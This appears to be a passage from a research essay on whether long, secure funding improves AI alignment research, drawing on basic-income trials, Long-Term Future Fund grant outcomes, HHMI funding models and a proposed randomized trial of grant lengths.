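*Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) tests this prediction on a program that paid struggling artists in New York State $1,000 a month for 18 months. Recipients spent about 3.9 more hours a week on art than comparable artists, and about 2.4 fewer on other work. Their total earnings fell by about $11,600 a year, close to the $12,000 a year they received. The researchers describe their results for general readers in From Common Ground's *We studied what happened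 when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month*.

The hours moved in the direction the model predicts, but the fall in earnings looks too large for the change in hours to explain. A cut of 2.4 hours a week is about 125 hours a year, and each of those hours would have to pay $93 to account for the whole fall. Other differences between the two groups may have contributed. WashU's *Guaranteed income improved artists’ finances, innovation* reports that another evaluation of the same programme found no reduction in other income. Both evaluations found that artists spent more time on art, so that result is more reliable than either figure for earnings.

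### Trials with other people

Trials in the general population have had different results. In the largest recent American trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes in two states $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, gave 2,000 unemployed people an unconditional payment in 2017 and 2018. In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on middle incomes, and the research institute DIW Berlin published results in 2025.

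| | United States | Finland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Effect on paid work | a little over an hour a week less | about six days more in the second year | no clear change from about 40 hours a week |
| Effect on job choice and training | no better jobs, no clear effect on degrees | no clear effect on self-employment income in the first year | more job changes and more study |

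The American trial gives the most support to sceptics. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' income excluding the grant fell by about $2,000 a year, a sixth of the grant. An earlier version, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), reported a drop of about $1,500 and a fall of 2 percentage points in labour market participation.

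Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They became more interested in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one. Vivalt and colleagues concluded that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work. Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level, whereas the Irish artists still reported large improvements after two years.

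By contrast, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised American trials. Only four of these had paid 500 people or more, so the average depends heavily on small studies.

In Finland, people kept the payment when they found a job, which gave them more reason to take one than ordinary unemployment benefit did. The increase in work was small, and the payment may not have caused it, because the government changed the rules for other unemployed people in 2018. The German trial was too small to detect modest changes in hours, but most of its participants had full-time jobs and evidently did not quit in large numbers when given three years of payments.

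Part of the contrast with artists comes from what each study counts as work. Irish artists cut their hours in ordinary jobs by more than the Americans did, but they look more industrious because the surveys counted painting and rehearsing as work, even when unpaid. The artists already had something else they wanted and were qualified to do. For most people in the American trial, a paid job was their main work. Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment studies, reports that 58% of the American participants had jobs at the start and 57% were parents, so many had good uses for an extra hour at home.

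### Which group do alignment researchers resemble?

A researcher who does alignment work in the evenings after a software job is in much the same position as the Irish artists. The Kagoshima developer worked part-time for some of his four years in the field, and an unconditional payment then would probably have led to more alignment research. Wentworth already lived on grants in 2021 and had no side job to give up. Five years of guaranteed funding could have changed which problems he worked on, but would have freed little more than the few days he spent on applications.

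This difference limits what the pilots can show about funding security. Irish recipients had both more money and more certainty than the control group, and the trial could not separate the effects of the two. A better test for alignment would pay two groups of researchers the same amount each year, but guarantee it to one group for five years and require the other to reapply every year. None of these trials made a similar comparison.

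Pay is another difference. €325 a week is €16,900 a year, less than a fifth of the $90,000 Wentworth made, ignoring exchange rates. It was enough to replace a few hours in a poorly paid job, but not a salary in industry. A separate New York programme came closer, paying artists a salary of $65,000 a year for two years. In a survey reported in the Rockefeller Institute's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts*, 86% of respondents said the salary covered their basic needs and 91% said it made them feel financially secure. The answers don't show how much it changed their work.

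The Irish lottery also drew from all applicants who met a low standard, while alignment funders usually pick the applicants they think strongest. The lottery's average effect therefore includes artists whom a selective funder would have rejected. Strong researchers might use free time better than the average artist did, though, like the NIH applicants, they may need the grant less.

Artists and researchers also differ in who is supposed to benefit from their freedom. One aim of the Irish scheme was to let artists concentrate on their own creative work, so an artist who gave up commissions to paint what she liked was using the money as intended. But an alignment researcher who left the field's problems for more elegant ones would not be using a grant as its funders intended.

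The last difference is the cost of equipment. After a year, Irish recipients were spending an amount equal to almost 40% of their payment on their practice, mostly on equipment and materials. An extra €550 a month can buy a sculptor a lot of materials, but it would buy very little computing for a researcher who trains or studies large AI models.

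## What has open-ended support produced in alignment research?

Nobody appears to have compared alignment researchers who received open-ended support with a control group, as the Irish government did with its artists. The evidence consists of one quick review of early grants, a few individual histories and the impressions of people in the field. None of it can show what the grantees would have done without the money.

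### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what had become of grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Most of the money came from the April round, which gave $875,150 to 21 grantees, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). By the time Sempere checked, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

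He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee. He then asked whether the grant had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something of similar value if the plan had changed.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
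| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better, and the rate rises to 74% if all six unclear grants also succeeded. Sempere described the success rate as 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money that went to successful grants. The unclear grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. When he followed up on some of the grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found that several had done work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge.

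These figures cover all the fund's causes, not just alignment research. They include $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos explaining alignment and $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) reports that he had also received $41,337 from the same fund for his own research. His assessment of the fund's results was still unflattering.

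Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the rest. That supports choosing people on their record, but it also means many of them had to start without pay. In the comments, Sempere added that most individuals doing research had visibly done well, and that the others seemed to have had vaguer plans. This would count against open-ended grants, except that he suspected he had judged plans vague because they had failed.

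A success rate is also weak evidence of whether the fund's risks paid off. One commenter noted that 99% of the benefit could have come from a single grant, possibly even one that Sempere had rated as disappointing. The head of EA Funds at the time, whose first reaction was the opposite of Sempere's, wondered whether so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks, though he wasn't sure he would stand by that.

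### Why there are so few later reviews

*Review of past grants*, a critical post on the same forum, asked for a thorough evaluation of everything EA Funds had paid for since 2017. It reported many independent researchers whose grants had not led to a published paper, but gave no count. A fund manager asked for a list of the cases to check against the grantees' progress reports. He agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations, and said it had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results.

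The fund closed two years later without filling the gap. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains the decision and what will happen to the money, but gives no figures on what grantees achieved. EA Funds calls the old fund highly impactful but offers no evaluation to support this. It expects most of the successor's grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. It has promised quarterly reports that include assessments of impact, and the first should appear before the end of 2026.

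An outsider could not fully repeat Sempere's exercise for the later years because some grantees asked for privacy. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked for no public report. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that over the next 11 months another 13 grantees asked for no public report and 25 asked for anonymity. Grantees may want privacy for many reasons, including an expectation that their work will fail.

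The best source would be the fund's own files. Grantees had to submit a progress report every six months, so EA Funds should have years of reports covering failures as well as successes. The reports would need checking, since grantees wrote them for a funder they might apply to again, but they could at least show how many people finished what they started or changed direction.

### John Wentworth's research on abstraction

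Wentworth is probably the best-documented case of an individual receiving increasingly open-ended support. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Later that year its managers recommended another $50,000 for six months of general research. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described this grant as more open-ended than his earlier ones and justified it by his experience.

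The second grant came from a private donor because the fund's managers worried that general research might include work that a charity could not legally pay for. They sent a $60,000 request for "independent study" to a private donor for a similar reason. Some of the pressure to specify a project therefore comes from charity law rather than from a belief that plans improve research.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds, including AI systems, will tend to summarise the world using the same concepts. If it is true, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify its goals. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about their positions soon makes detailed prediction impossible. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box then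 help predict what the gas will do, so a human, an alien or a superintelligence would all have to use those quantities.

By the end of 2023, about four years after his first grant, Wentworth and a colleague had turned this idea into a mathematical definition. They call a piece of information a natural latent if anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one part of the system by looking at another, and if anyone can work it out from any one of several parts alone. The temperature of a gas in a box roughly qualifies, because someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one corner by looking at a distant one, and a thermometer gives the same reading in any corner.

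*Natural Latents* (2025), a paper from this line of research, shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that agents with different ways of describing the world can translate between their concepts. The guarantee holds only in principle, since the agents still have to work out which words refer to which things. The paper describes its conditions as a first step.

In *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of his research, Wentworth wrote that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem. He also wrote that much remains unsolved, since the theory identifies which information matters but not how to represent it, what laws connect the quantities, or how a neural network stores them. His main aim in 2025 was to find the next foothold, though he did not yet know what it would look like.

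One reader replied that Wentworth was making little progress by his own standards. A year earlier, he and his colleague had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track. The reader thought they had looked at too few examples before attempting a general theory, and had lumped together kinds of concept that linguists distinguish in introductory courses. But the reader had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024. This is often a problem in judging such research, because few people know it well enough and most of those who do have a stake in it.

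Wentworth's case gives some support to funding people instead of projects. He stayed with a difficult question for years and produced theorems that other people can check. But he did it on a series of short grants, so it doesn't show that researchers need long ones. Greater freedom didn't change his subject either, since he worked on abstraction under a grant that required it and continued under the next one, which didn't. He had also begun before anyone paid him, like many of the successful grantees in Sempere's review.

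### General support for an institute, and a game that never appeared

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, received much larger grants for general support. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 and, in 2017, $3.75 million over three years. The second grant followed a very favourable outside review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

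In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Two years later it said that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority.

Supporters of funding security can point out that MIRI tried something difficult, admitted that it hadn't worked and moved on, as an organisation with secure funding should. Sceptics can answer that this took about three years, and that outsiders still have little evidence of whether the attempt was a good one. Secrecy makes the argument hard to settle. Other researchers can learn from a failed approach only if they can find out what went wrong, and general support did not require MIRI to tell them.

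Donors continue to give open-ended support to theoretical research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $165,000 in general support for a network of researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals.

The clearest failure in the public record was a grant for a specific project, not open-ended support. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a company, Lone Pine Games, to develop and market a video game about why it is hard to design an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* reported finding no trace of the game.

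The manager who had assessed the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. He said the fund had made it when money was unusually plentiful, and that he probably wouldn't make it again. Another manager believed the company had worked the hours it promised. The fund had agreed on a specific product but had not tied its payments to progress. The second manager said that doing so could easily double the time it takes to assess an application.

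The same manager rejected the suggestion that people with failed projects had been slacking. He had talked to grantees, including unsuccessful ones, and thought they were overworked more often than people in comparable jobs. That is some evidence against moral hazard, though grantees have good reason to seem busy when they talk to a funder.

### Has anyone tried long, open-ended funding?

In one LessWrong discussion, a poster urged funders to give money to young researchers with ideas and ask no questions. Someone who had received early-career support replied that funders had already tried this many times without getting any field-changing research. He compared funding to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns how well each slot machine pays only by playing it. Since the funders had known that success was unlikely, he thought the disappointing results should lower their hopes only a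 little. He supported continuing such grants but with a higher bar.

His evidence was informal, and he had no statistics. He had met many people with grants to learn new skills or change career, mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund, and many members of his MATS group had received money to continue their research afterwards. Relatively little seemed to have come of this funding.

The opposing commenter, who wanted commitments of at least two years with few required outputs, said those grants were nothing like a proper attempt. An Open Philanthropy employee said that most of its career grants, apart from those for PhDs, did last less than a year.

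The sceptic then conceded that the two-year scheme differed from what funders had tried, and called it a great programme. He still worried that newcomers who set out to find original ideas would waste a lot of effort, as he had done before he understood what makes alignment difficult. He thought they should study existing theory first. His opponent cared more about whether people kept asking why a question mattered than about what they read, and expected those who kept asking to reach the central problems.

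The sceptic was looking for research that changed the field, while his opponent would also count a convincing argument that a whole class of approaches cannot work. They might therefore disagree about whether a researcher who spent three years producing such an argument had succeeded.

The existing record can settle little, as a rough calculation shows. If one short grant in 50 leads to field-changing work, a funder that made 100 of them would still have a 13% chance of seeing no such result. If the true rate is one in 200, that chance is 61%. A hundred short grants without such a result are therefore between four and five times as likely under the lower rate, which is meaningful evidence about short grants but almost no evidence about long ones.

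Testing long grants by the same standard would be expensive. At a success rate of one in 50, a funder would need about 150 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one field-changing result. Paying each recipient Wentworth's 2021 income for three years would cost about $40 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in total. A realistic test would need to use earlier signs of progress, such as experienced researchers' opinions of each person's work, and the two sides would need to agree on those signs in advance.

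### Where former fellows and grantees go

Training programmes can more easily count how many people stay in the field. In a survey of early alumni that MATS published in 2024, nearly four in five respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. But MATS picks applicants who already want to do this work, so many of them would have found another way in. People who have left the field are also less likely to fill in a survey about it.

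The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had similar doubts about their own grants. Adam Gleave, who assessed several applications from PhD students in 2021, thought that most talented people could find funding for a PhD elsewhere. He expected that the fund's money would usually help them start a programme sooner and would rarely change their careers. He also worried that a disproportionate share of applicants would be people other funders had turned down. If he was right on both points, a list of successful former grantees would exaggerate the fund's effect.

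Retention is more informative when people have other careers to return to. In 2021 the fund gave $305,000 to PIBBSS, a summer fellowship that brings people from fields such as evolutionary biology into alignment. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the grant, feared that the fellows might not stay, and supported it partly to find out. Even so, counting those who stay doesn't measure what they discover. A programme could keep everyone in the field by steering them towards low-risk work that makes them employable.

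### How far the academic evidence carries over

Funders have so little direct evidence that they have to rely on studies of other fields. Theoretical alignment research most resembles mathematics, since it needs few staff and little equipment, and a stipend covers nearly everything a theorist requires. The study of Fields medallists is therefore the closest guide to what security might do for established theorists. After winning, the medallists moved into distant subjects and published less. The decline in mathematicians' output after tenure is also more relevant than the steady output of biologists.

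Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and largely on which unsolved problems are important. Alignment theorists can also check proofs, including those in *Natural Latents*, but they disagree about whether a given theorem is progress towards a safe AI system. A mathematician who moves into a new subject still has colleagues there who can recognise good work, while an alignment theorist may have almost none. Open-ended support therefore carries a greater risk that an alignment theorist will spend years on something unimportant.

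Tenured mathematicians also have departments around them. Gleave set a high bar for funding long periods of independent research because he thought few people can be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year, partly because Shimi already had a PhD and Hubinger would mentor him for about an hour a week. The grant did not make Shimi secure enough to work at his best. He later told the fund that money was tight, and it gave him another $17,355.

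Experimental alignment research is more like laboratory science. In 2021 the fund offered up to $200,000 in unrestricted money to David Krueger, who was starting an alignment group at Cambridge. The laboratory he was joining had only about two graphics processors per student, and these are the chips used to train AI models. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could attempt and wasted their time. Another $250,000 grant paid for one software developer for a year. By comparison, Wentworth's open-ended grant paid him at a rate of $100,000 a year.

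For this kind of work, the studies of HHMI investigators and of gaps in NIH funding are better guides than evidence from the Fields Medal, because they cover researchers who need staff and equipment as well as a salary. But even a well-funded alignment experimenter outside the AI companies may be unable to study the inner workings of the most advanced models, because the companies control access to them.

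Professors receive rewards that an alignment fund can't offer. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone asked why the fund based stipends on industry salaries instead of academic ones. A commenter replied that much of a professor's compensation is prestige, tenure and power over graduate students. Studies of tenure and HHMI measure the combined effects of security and status, so a five-year stipend might have a smaller effect on someone whom no university or company would recognise afterwards.

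The biggest obstacle is measuring quality. Most of the academic studies treat highly cited papers as the best ones, but an alignment paper can collect citations because it is useful for building AI products. For example, thousands of papers cite a 2017 paper, with Paul Christiano as lead author, on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. Companies used the method to make chatbots more helpful, but alignment researchers still disagree about how much it helps with controlling systems more capable than people.

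Citation counts can also leave out work that the field values. Gleave was concerned that Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations, but he particularly liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, posted on the Alignment Forum.

Changes of topic are easier to measure than changes in quality, because an observer can see whether a theorist has moved from abstraction to something else without deciding whether either topic is important. If funders began to offer longer grants, they could find out fairly soon whether security changes what alignment researchers work on. They would learn much later whether the new work is better, if they could find out at all.

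## How can funders combine security with selection?

A funder can promise researchers years of support and still stop paying some of them, if it decides in advance when it will judge them and how much warning they will get. HHMI has funded biologists this way for decades. Alignment funders have tried parts of other designs, mostly with small sums and short terms.

### Probation, then a long commitment

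HHMI reviews its investigators leniently the first time and more strictly after that, and it can renew their seven-year appointments indefinitely. Investigators become HHMI employees but keep their laboratories at their own universities.

HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* provides full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years after a failed review. An investigator who leaves at least nine months early to continue research at an approved institution can ask HHMI to give that institution the money HHMI would otherwise have spent, up to $1.5 million. Without this option, investigators who found a new funder quickly would have a reason to stay until the money ran out.

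HHMI investigators who have passed at least two reviews can ask to swap the next one for a final five years of support. HHMI still checks their written materials, and they can't reverse the choice. Those who take the review get seven years plus at least two years' notice if they pass, and two years if they fail. Counting only expected years of support, the swap is better for people who think their chance of passing is below about 43%. It therefore encourages investigators who expect to fail to accept a final term.

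Giving two years' notice to investigators who fail review is relatively inexpensive. Harvard Medical School puts HHMI's spending at roughly $11 million per investigator over seven years, so two years' notice costs around $3 million for each investigator who fails. If a fifth fail each review, notice adds an average of 0.4 years of spending to every seven, or about 6%.

This design answers the objection that a funder can't correct its mistakes once it has guaranteed support. It works for HHMI partly because the scientists it takes have already held an independent faculty post for at least seven years. Others have therefore paid for much of their probation, and HHMI can pass nearly everyone at the first review. An alignment fund that takes newcomers would need to turn many of them down at that stage.

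HHMI's Freeman Hrabowski Scholars program is a closer model for early careers. It gives new laboratory heads five years of funding, then five more if they pass an evaluation. A smaller version for alignment might pay a stipend for one year, then promise four or five more years to those who pass a review. As the earlier example with 60 person-years showed, one early review followed by freedom does much less harm than a review every year.

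### A commitment that always runs two years ahead

With a three-year grant, a researcher's security shrinks every month. A rolling commitment avoids this. Each year the funder reviews the researcher's work and normally adds another year, so the researcher always has at least two years of support left. If the funder does not add a year, the remaining two years serve as notice.

Suppose a fund supports 50 researchers at $150,000 each, or $7.5 million a year, and does not renew five of them each year. To keep its promises if its income stopped, it would need a reserve large enough to pay all 50 through their notice periods.

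| Notice | Reserve | Most that notice adds to yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $3.75 million | $0.375 million (5%) |
| One year | $7.5 million | $0.75 million (10%) |
| Two years | $15 million | $1.5 million (20%) |

These are upper limits, because some people will find another job before their notice ends. Those who stay will presumably go on doing research, so the fund will still be paying for research. If it couldn't spend more than $7.5 million a year, it could support about 42 researchers with eight others on notice.

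The reserve is the harder part. A fund that depends on quarterly donations would struggle to set aside $15 million, which is the least that Habryka expected donors to give in the whole first round of Lightcone Commons. Public funders face a similar problem, because paying for later years in advance leaves less of this year's budget for other applicants. In 2026, the US National Human Genome Research Institute is committing several years of money at once to all its new awards for early-career scientists. According to NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026), this gives the scientists more stability but limits each project to four years.

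Advance notice that funding will end would help most with gambles like Mario Capecchi's, which Azoulay and colleagues describe. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had those results in time. Two years' notice would have given him longer to get them.

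A rolling commitment still includes a yearly review, which could push researchers back towards low-risk research. A funder could reduce that pressure by stopping support only after two bad reviews in a row. No alignment funder appears to offer such a commitment to individuals.

### Letting experienced researchers choose

The LessWrong commenter who wanted two-year commitments also proposed giving each established alignment researcher five tokens, each of which would fund one person for two years with no questions asked. The researcher would talk to each recipient occasionally and could recommend more support if the recipient's thinking was developing well.

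This addresses the complaint that committees reject unusual ideas, because one enthusiastic expert is enough. It also gives newcomers some of the guidance that money alone doesn't provide. But an expert who meets five people for an hour each every two weeks spends more than three working weeks a year doing so, and a 2026 overview of hiring in the field found that researchers senior enough to mentor others were scarce.

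Manifund's regranting programme, which gives experts a budget to distribute as they choose, is the closest existing scheme. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made by 14 of these experts between April 2025 and June 2026, totalling $2.0 million, an average of about $14,000 per grant. All ten grants of $50,000 or more went to organisations, a blogging fellowship or a film. The grants to individuals included $38,000 for general career support and $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety.

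One expert, Marius Hobbhahn, had planned to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure. Letting experts choose whom to fund evidently doesn't guarantee that researchers get long-term support. The budgets were also too small for that. The average expert gave away about $143,000 in those 15 months, while supporting five people for two years at Wentworth's 2021 income would cost $900,000. Giving all 14 experts that much would cost $12.6 million.

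The other danger is that experts choose people like themselves. In The Transmitter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for investigator program*, the neuroscientist Cory Miller claimed that the vast majority of HHMI investigators had trained with another HHMI investigator. He gave no figures, and talented students may seek out the best laboratories anyway. But alignment is a much smaller field than biology, so a token scheme should include researchers who disagree about what matters and stop them from funding their own students or employees.

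### Support that belongs to the researcher

A fellowship can also follow a researcher from one employer to another, which addresses the control an employer gains over the work by providing a secure salary. If members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had held such fellowships in 2024, they could have continued their research elsewhere when the company dissolved the team, though they would have lost access to its models and computing power.

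The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, partly combines security with selection in its Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship. The fellowship isn't tied to one university, but students must be admitted to a PhD programme, work on preventing existential risks from AI, and find a supervisor who confirms support for that work. They must also attend annual workshops and send a progress report of about a page each year.

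A one-page report is a light burden. The LessWrong commenter who criticised the fellowship's request for a technical specification called the supervisor condition extremely reasonable, even necessary. But the commenter thought professors had an incentive to promise freedom they wouldn't give, because the promise brings them a funded student. Another participant thought such a PhD could make sense for a student, as one of the few ways to get stable funding for several years, but made little sense for a funder that wanted new approaches to the core problems.

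A funder could deal with much of this by letting students change supervisor or university without losing their stipend. HHMI lets investigators move between institutions, but its *Laboratory Head Transfers* requires at least seven years between moves. HHMI's Hanna Gray fellowships covered a riskier career stage. According to Inside Philanthropy, they offered scientists up to $1.5 million over eight years, from postdoctoral work to their first faculty post.

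A grant that researchers can take with them from one host to another costs the funder little more than an ordinary grant of the same length, although hosts may charge for space. The risk is that nobody takes responsibility for the researcher. A university can treat a student who brings outside money as a guest, and an independent fellow may have no colleagues.

### Endowed posts and prizes

An endowed post, like many university chairs, pays a salary from the returns on invested money. It gives the strongest protection against a donor who loses interest. At a return of 4% a year, a salary of $150,000 requires an endowment of $3.75 million, enough to pay five people that salary for five years. Endowing all 50 posts in the earlier example would cost $187.5 million. Endowing posts is a poor use of money for funders who expect AI to transform alignment research within a decade, unless the terms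 let the holder or trustees spend down the capital.

Prizes don't require funders to predict who will do well, because judges can look at finished work. A prize of $270,000 would cover three years at Wentworth's 2021 income. But winners have to support themselves until they win, which favours people with savings or a secure job. In the period above, Manifund's experts made one grant labelled as retroactive, of about $1,000 for presenting a poster.

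Some awards in biology fall between a prize and a grant. Azoulay and colleagues describe two that went to promising new laboratory heads. The Pew scholarship paid $60,000 a year for four years, and the Searle scholarship paid $80,000 a year for three. These amounts were only about a third of a typical R01 grant, so the winners still had to raise other money.

A funder could combine a modest guaranteed stipend with a large prize for important results, an arrangement that would resemble the best contract in Manso's model. The stipend would let people try something risky, and the prize would give them a reason to finish it. But prize judges would have to agree on what counts as progress in alignment, so the prize might work better for experiments and proofs than for new ways of thinking about the problem.

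### Accountability without deliverables

A funder that asks for no particular result could still require researchers to publish a short note every few months on what they tried, what they learned and why they dropped any ideas. Such notes would let others learn from failures, which they mostly couldn't do with MIRI's private research. If a result might be dangerous to publish, the researcher could show it to a trusted colleague instead.

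Funders can review researchers' work without counting papers, as HHMI does. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years but could submit only five for review, along with a short plan. They defended their work in person before distinguished scientists from outside HHMI. The process took six weeks. Investigators also met every year to present and criticise each other's research.

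Visits like those Weaver recommended at the Rockefeller Foundation can do something similar for people who work alone. But researchers may hide their doubts and failures from a visitor who also decides on renewal, so it would be better for someone else to make that decision. Informal advice can also become pressure. Nintil repeats a second-hand story about an HHMI investigator who quit after HHMI pushed him to use newer and fancier tools than he thought he needed.

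A funder can set rules about conduct that don't depend on research results. It can end support for fraud or harassment, and require researchers to disclose consulting work and shares in AI companies. HHMI goes further and restricts the company positions and senior administrative jobs that its investigators can take. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about outside activities suggests that an unconditional stipend needs stricter limits on other work than a project grant does.

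The people who choose researchers need rules as well. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 from her Manifund budget, she disclosed that her employer had been working with Lightcone. Disclosure lets outsiders notice favouritism but doesn't prevent it. For multi-year commitments, funders should also require approval from someone with no tie to the applicant.

### A trial of one-year and four-year support

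None of these designs shows whether security itself improves alignment research. To test this, a group of funders could select every applicant above an agreed bar, then draw lots to decide who gets one year of support and who gets four. Both groups would receive the same yearly pay, and people in the one-year group could reapply each year. After five years, judges who did not know how long each grant lasted would rate each person's best work.

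The judges would have to rate everyone in the original draw, including people who had left the field. If they rated only those still working, the one-year group could look better because its weakest members had lost their funding. Judges in such a small field would also recognise some of the work, so the organisers should ask them to guess each person's group and check whether their guesses are better than chance.

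The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. The table shows the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. It assumes that judges would rate the work of 25% of the one-year group as excellent.

| Share of four-year group with excellent work | People needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 | 116 |
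| 40% | 152 | 304 |
| 35% | 329 | 658 |
| 30% | 1,251 | 2,502 |

A rise from 25% to 40% would be a large effect. A relative increase of 43%, the lower estimate for HHMI investigators' top papers, would raise the share only to about 36%, and detecting it would require nearly 300 people per group.

The trial would need to be larger still if the judging were unreliable. If judges mistook a fifth of excellent work for ordinary work and a fifth of ordinary work for excellent, a true rise from 25% to 40% would look like a rise from 35% to 44%. Detecting that would take about 460 people per group, three times as many as with accurate judging. Several judges should therefore rate each person, and before the trial begins the organisers should test how often the judges agree.

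*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and that this number was growing by 21% a year. At that rate there would be about 730 in 2026, so a 304-person trial would need more than 40% of them. The estimate relies on staff pages, LinkedIn and informed guesses, and one commenter argued that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. Even if it is, many of these people have jobs at AI companies or government institutes and would have no reason to enter a lottery for a stipend.

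There are too few theorists to run a trial on them alone. The analysis counts eight people at organisations devoted to agent foundations, excluding MIRI, which it lists as closed in 2024. It omits most independent researchers, including Wentworth, but there can't be hundreds of them. Newcomers are easier to find, since the 2026 overview of hiring projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. A trial could recruit enough of them, but its result would be weak evidence about researchers with long records, who have the best claim to long support.

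Supporting 150 people for four years at $150,000 a year each would cost $90 million. The one-year group would cost at least another $22.5 million, and as much as $90 million if everyone in it won renewal. The upper total, $180 million, is a little more than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Funders would want to pay for much of this research anyway, so learning from it would add far less than the total to their spending.

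Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A trial that assigned researchers by lottery in 2027 would report its results in 2032, which could be too late if AI progresses as fast as Resolution expects. The judges could also rate the work after two years, but that would favour the one-year group, whose members would need work to show by then.
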